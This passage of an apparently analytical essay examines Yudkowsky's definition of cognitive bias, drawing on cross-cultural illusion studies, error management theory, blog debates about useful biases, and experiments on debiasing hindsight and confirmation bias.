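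Amir and Firestone also found problems in Segall's data. His team's exclusion rules, one of which dropped people who chose the illusory answer every time, removed more than half the sample in some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu score would have been closer to the Western ones. Most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses anyway. In a 1905 study, the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the Indian jungle, showed a stronger illusion than the English did.

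This is persuasive against the idea that culture creates the illusion, but less decisive about whether culture makes it stronger or weaker, which Amir and Firestone treat as a separate and less interesting claim. Researchers comparing city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in rural Namibia have also reported large differences with other figures, including the café wall illusion, in which rows of offset tiles make parallel lines look tilted.

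If people in some society didn't make a particular error, that wouldn't necessarily count against calling it a bias, because Yudkowsky requires the mental machinery to be universal but doesn't say the error must be. Near-sightedness, for example, is more common in industrialised societies, where people spend more time reading, though people everywhere have much the same kind of eyes. A bias could arise the same way, if machinery that everyone shares went wrong only in certain surroundings. Such an error would have both a cultural cause and a universal one, and Yudkowsky doesn't say which determines whether it counts as a bias.

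### Errors that are worth making

Even when an error clearly comes from universal machinery, the machinery may be working well. Martie Haselton and other evolutionary psychologists argued this in *Adaptive Rationality* (2009), dividing the evidence for biases into heuristics, error management effects and experimental artifacts. The artifacts appear when experimenters pose a problem in a form that human minds did not evolve to handle, such as percentages instead of counts. Enke's cancer question gives this some support, but about three-quarters of answers were still wrong when students had counts and a diagram, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

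Error management applies when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose someone walking through long grass hears a rustle, and 5% of such rustles are venomous snakes. Jumping back takes 1 unit of effort and always prevents a bite, which would be 100 times as bad. Over 100 rustles, she would lose 100 units by jumping every time and 500 by never jumping. She should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. If she treats every rustle as a snake, she will be wrong 95 times in 100, always in the same direction, but she will still do much better than someone who treats every rustle as the wind and is wrong only five times.

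Haselton and colleagues therefore deny that such a tendency is a design flaw. Natural selection favours whatever helps people survive and reproduce, and a mind that made the fewest errors could have done worse at both. Haselton gives the example that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. On her account, missing a chance to mate reduced the number of children ancestral men had more than being rejected did.

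Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this because he judges mental machinery by its accuracy, not by whether it helped people's ancestors. One of his examples, a talent for winning political arguments, may have helped them a great deal.

The snake example also shows that caution doesn't require a false belief. The walker could correctly believe that there is a 5% chance of a snake and still jump. She would be just as safe as someone who felt sure that every rustle was a snake, and she would have an advantage if the consequences of a bite changed. On an island where all the snakes are harmless, she could work out that she no longer needed to jump.

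## What did the definition do for the rationalist project?

Yudkowsky judged mental machinery by its accuracy because his readers wanted to improve their accuracy. They were the start of the rationalist project, in which people around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong tried to reason better through deliberate practice. In the book made from his posts, *… What's a Bias, Again?* comes between "Why Truth? And…", on the reasons for wanting true beliefs, and "Availability", on one source of bias. Readers therefore learn the goal, then what kind of thing obstructs it, and then start on examples.

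New readers still take this route. *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #67 (Tuesday 1/27)* (2026) announces a meeting of a weekly group in Berkeley, California, partly for people new to the Sequences. The announcements for a session three weeks earlier and one in November 2024 both link to *What's a Bias?*. The essay was required reading for one session, and the organisers suggested that people look for the weakest point in each essay they had read.

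### A means to truth

Yudkowsky says that people want the truth, for whatever reason, and that biases are a problem because they get in the way. He tells readers that they don't start out with a moral duty to reduce bias. He worried that someone might adopt "rationality" as a social obligation and use its techniques without understanding what they are for. For example, a woman might join a group whose members all know that people are overconfident, and learn to say "70%" whenever she feels 90% sure. If her 90% answers were already right nine times in ten, following this rule would make her less accurate.

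The shorter text adds that people should stop using the term "cognitive bias" if it doesn't help them. This is sensible advice, though odd in an essay about what the term means. Psychologists may never agree on whether anchoring is a bias or a result of limited computing power, but someone about to negotiate a salary should watch out for the first number mentioned either way.

In 2007 Hanson argued that the category of bias is useful, and the economist Arnold Kling quoted and answered his argument on the economics website Econlib (2007). Some errors have causes specific to their subject, while others come from general tendencies that people can identify. Hanson argued that correcting a general tendency often takes less effort than correcting specific errors one at a time. A builder who underestimates how long every job takes could study the delays in plumbing, roofing and wiring separately,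 or he could add a third to all his estimates. Yudkowsky's definition suggests where to look for such tendencies, since people use the same mental machinery on many subjects.

Kling thought most biases matter less than this suggests. He compared the search for truth to a parlour game in which a player makes a guess and hears "warmer" or "colder". A player who makes many biased guesses may end up closer than one who makes a single unbiased guess. The exception is confirmation bias, because a player who hears "colder" as "warmer" may learn nothing from further guesses.

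This is reasonable for builders, who soon find out how long a job took. It is less comforting where feedback is rare or misleading, and Yudkowsky had such cases in mind. In his 2006 draft chapter, he argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, it will probably be by mistake, and nobody will be able to learn from it. Smaller disasters can mislead people too. He cited research on flood plains, where people seem to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst possible. After engineers build dams and levees, floods become rarer, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. A family behind a new levee could take each dry year as evidence that they were judging the risk well, even though a flood could still come over the top.

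### Can a bias be useful?

In *Useful bias* (March 2007), Adrian Tschoegl suggested that some biases help people solve problems. One of his two examples from his training as an infantry officer was about walking through a wood to a point on a road. The officer will drift a little, so if he heads straight for the point, he may not know whether to turn left or right when he reaches the road. If he aims well to the left, he knows to turn right. For example, if his drift has a standard deviation of 100 metres, aiming 300 metres to the left will bring him out on the left more than 99 times in 100.

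The other example was an artillery observer who doesn't know the distance to a target. He deliberately sends the first shot too far, then halves the distance between shots as he corrects. On average, this finds the target faster than approaching it in equal steps.

One reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, distinguished decisions from beliefs. The observer knows he is overshooting, and the method depends on his knowing it. If he believed the first shot would land on the target, he would be wrong about where his guns were pointing. In statistical terms, his first shots are biased because they land too far away on average, but his beliefs are not.

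Hal Finney gave a more difficult example, that of alcoholics who believe no amount of drinking is safe for them. He thought many of them could probably drink moderately if they were careful, so the belief may be false, but it protects them from giving too much weight to the pleasure of the next drink. Another commenter answered that an alcoholic who accepts that he doesn't fully control his behaviour can decide to abstain without believing anything false.

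That works for a man who can keep the whole argument in mind at a party, but one who can't may be safer with the false belief. The belief would then be good for his health but still an obstacle to truth, which is what Yudkowsky was asking about. If he learned it from a support group, it would be a mistake in Yudkowsky's sense, not a bias.

Four months after the original essay, Tschoegl noticed that the people in the blog discussion were still all using the word "bias" slightly differently. He meant something close to statistical bias, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean something largely unconscious that can't help lead to true beliefs. Hanson encouraged Yudkowsky to write a post explaining the distinctions, and Yudkowsky's posts on statistical and inductive bias followed within two weeks.

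### Are biases harder to correct than mistakes?

If mistakes are much easier to correct than biases once people notice them, as Yudkowsky says, then distinguishing between the two would have a practical use. People could correct false beliefs by checking facts, but they would need another method for biases.

In *Biases*, the introduction to the 2015 book, Rob Bensinger gives a reason to expect biases to be hard to correct. He describes a cognitive bias as a systematic error in how people think, and compares it to drawing balls from an urn in which the white ones are heavier and have sunk. A handful from the top will contain too many red balls, and a second handful may be no better. People can't see their own biases as easily as they can look into an urn, because being biased feels the same as being unbiased. In one study he cites, people predicted that knowing a famous artist had painted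 a picture would make it harder for them to judge it fairly. They were right, but afterwards they said their own judgments had been objective.

A false belief also feels like a true one, so this can't be the whole difference. How the error responds to correction may matter more. Yudkowsky mentions in his draft chapter that people judged accidents to cause as many deaths as disease, when disease causes about 16 times as many. One sentence is enough to correct that belief, but accidents will still come to mind more easily than illnesses, and the same person may then guess that murder kills more people than diabetes.

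As evidence that telling people about a bias doesn't remove it, Yudkowsky described an experiment on hindsight bias, which makes events seem more predictable to people who know that they happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. If debris lodged under the bridge in winter, it could cause a flood costing $1,000,000. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, so he was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The students heard one of three versions:

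- In a planning hearing, before any flood, 6 of 25 students (24%) chose to hire the operator.
- In a trial after a flood, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one.
- In the same trial with a warning about hindsight, 14 of 25 (56.0%) held it liable.

Yudkowsky concluded that judges "cannot simply instruct juries to avoid hindsight bias," but Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment was too small to show that. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between the two trials has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, so the results don't rule out that a warning removes more than half of the 34-point hindsight effect. Kamin and Rachlinski also pointed out that in earlier experiments where people overcame the bias, they had to state reasons why things might have turned out differently, while the students in this experiment only had to think about it.

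A later experiment had more success with a warning. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, asked 132 people online to read one of two court cases and estimate how likely the defendant's behaviour had been to lead to injury. Half first read a warning that people overestimate how likely an event was once they know it has happened. Their average estimate was 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for the others. Conklin thinks his warning worked because it came before the facts, whereas earlier ones came after them. But Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave a first warning after describing the flood and before any witness spoke, so the difference in timing is smaller than Conklin suggests.

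A bigger problem is that everyone in Conklin's experiment knew about the injury. Without estimates from people who didn't know, we can't tell whether 41.9% is about right, still too high or now too low. The warning also told people the likely direction of their error, so some may have just chosen a lower number. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2010), quoted a 1994 review by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke that describes this danger. In the studies they reviewed, warnings sometimes removed the error, but in other cases people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

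Training seems to work better than a warning alone. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested a single training session with either a video or a game that gave people practice and personal feedback. They found that the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. People also improved on types of problem that the training hadn't covered.

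Sellier and colleagues (2019) then tested a game against confirmation bias on students in real courses. The game combined a warning about the bias with lessons on its direction, feedback, and coaching. The students also solved a business case, without knowing that the researchers were using it to measure their bias. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete. The story makes racing seem the right choice, but the data show that the engine is almost certain to fail.

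Some of the 290 students played the game before the case, and the others played it after. Sellier and colleagues found that those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the worse answer. The training schedule determined the order, not deliberate random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* cautions that this is a single field experiment and needs repeating.

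Still, these results make it harder to believe that biases are always harder to correct than other errors. One training session reduced some biases for at least two months, while many false beliefs last for decades. But none of these experiments compared biases with mistakes directly, and the training left much of the bias in place. It may have taught people a habit, such as looking for evidence against their first idea, without changing the underlying mental machinery.

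### Which obstacles matter most?

Even if training works, people may be training against the wrong errors. In his August 2012 blog post *What are the optimal biases to overcome?*, the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz argued that Tversky and Kahneman had studied the biases that were easiest to prove, not the most important ones. They wanted to convince other academics that people are irrational, and a wheel of fortune was ideal for that because nobody could call its influence on people's estimates reasonable. But Swartz thought that when people fail to get what they want, the biggest problem is usually something more ordinary, like procrastination or fear, and very rarely anchoring or anything else on the psychologists' tests.

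One of Swartz's examples was Yudkowsky himself. The organisation Yudkowsky founded struggled for years until Luke Muehlhauser became its executive director. Swartz wrote that Muehlhauser had done more for Yudkowsky's goals there than Yudkowsky had, and that Yudkowsky readily agreed. Muehlhauser was surely no better at avoiding the standard biases, since he was still learning techniques from Yudkowsky. But he had bought *Nonprofits for Dummies* and done what it recommended.

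One organisation's recovery is weak evidence, and the two men probably differed in more than what they had read. A commenter also pointed out that Swartz's own self-help series had encouraged readers to fight confirmation bias without naming it.

Yudkowsky could accept much of the criticism anyway. In the longer text he describes the project as "acquiring personal skills of rationality" and says the challenge is to reach the truth, not to avoid failure. There are endless ways to fail, so there is more to say about how to succeed. Someone who wants to know how to run a charity should look for a good book about it, even though her ignorance isn't a bias by his definition.

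In *Don't just debias*, Ben Kuhn complained that people who talk about avoiding bias pay too little attention to variance. If a woman's time estimates are typically off by 50%, half of them too high and half too low, she may have no overall bias to correct, but she will still have trouble planning her week. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require errors to lean in one direction, and he tells readers to overcome obstacles whatever they are called. But a reader working through a list of named biases could easily overlook a problem like hers.

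Procrastination fits the definition less well. A man who watches television instead of doing his tax return, knowing it is due on Friday, may have no false belief about either. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had raised a related concern in his blog post *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008). He thought overcoming bias was important but had limits as a way of getting beliefs that help people achieve their goals.

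Yudkowsky later made some of the same criticisms of his own work. In his preface to the 2015 book, he wrote that his largest mistake was failing to realise that practising this way of thinking was harder than learning the theory. He also regretted choosing abstract problems over everyday ones, and writing too much about rational belief and too little about rational action. The book still has his definition of bias as an obstacle to truth, but Bensinger's introduction also counts as biases ways of thinking that fall short of "some other attainable goal, such as happiness".
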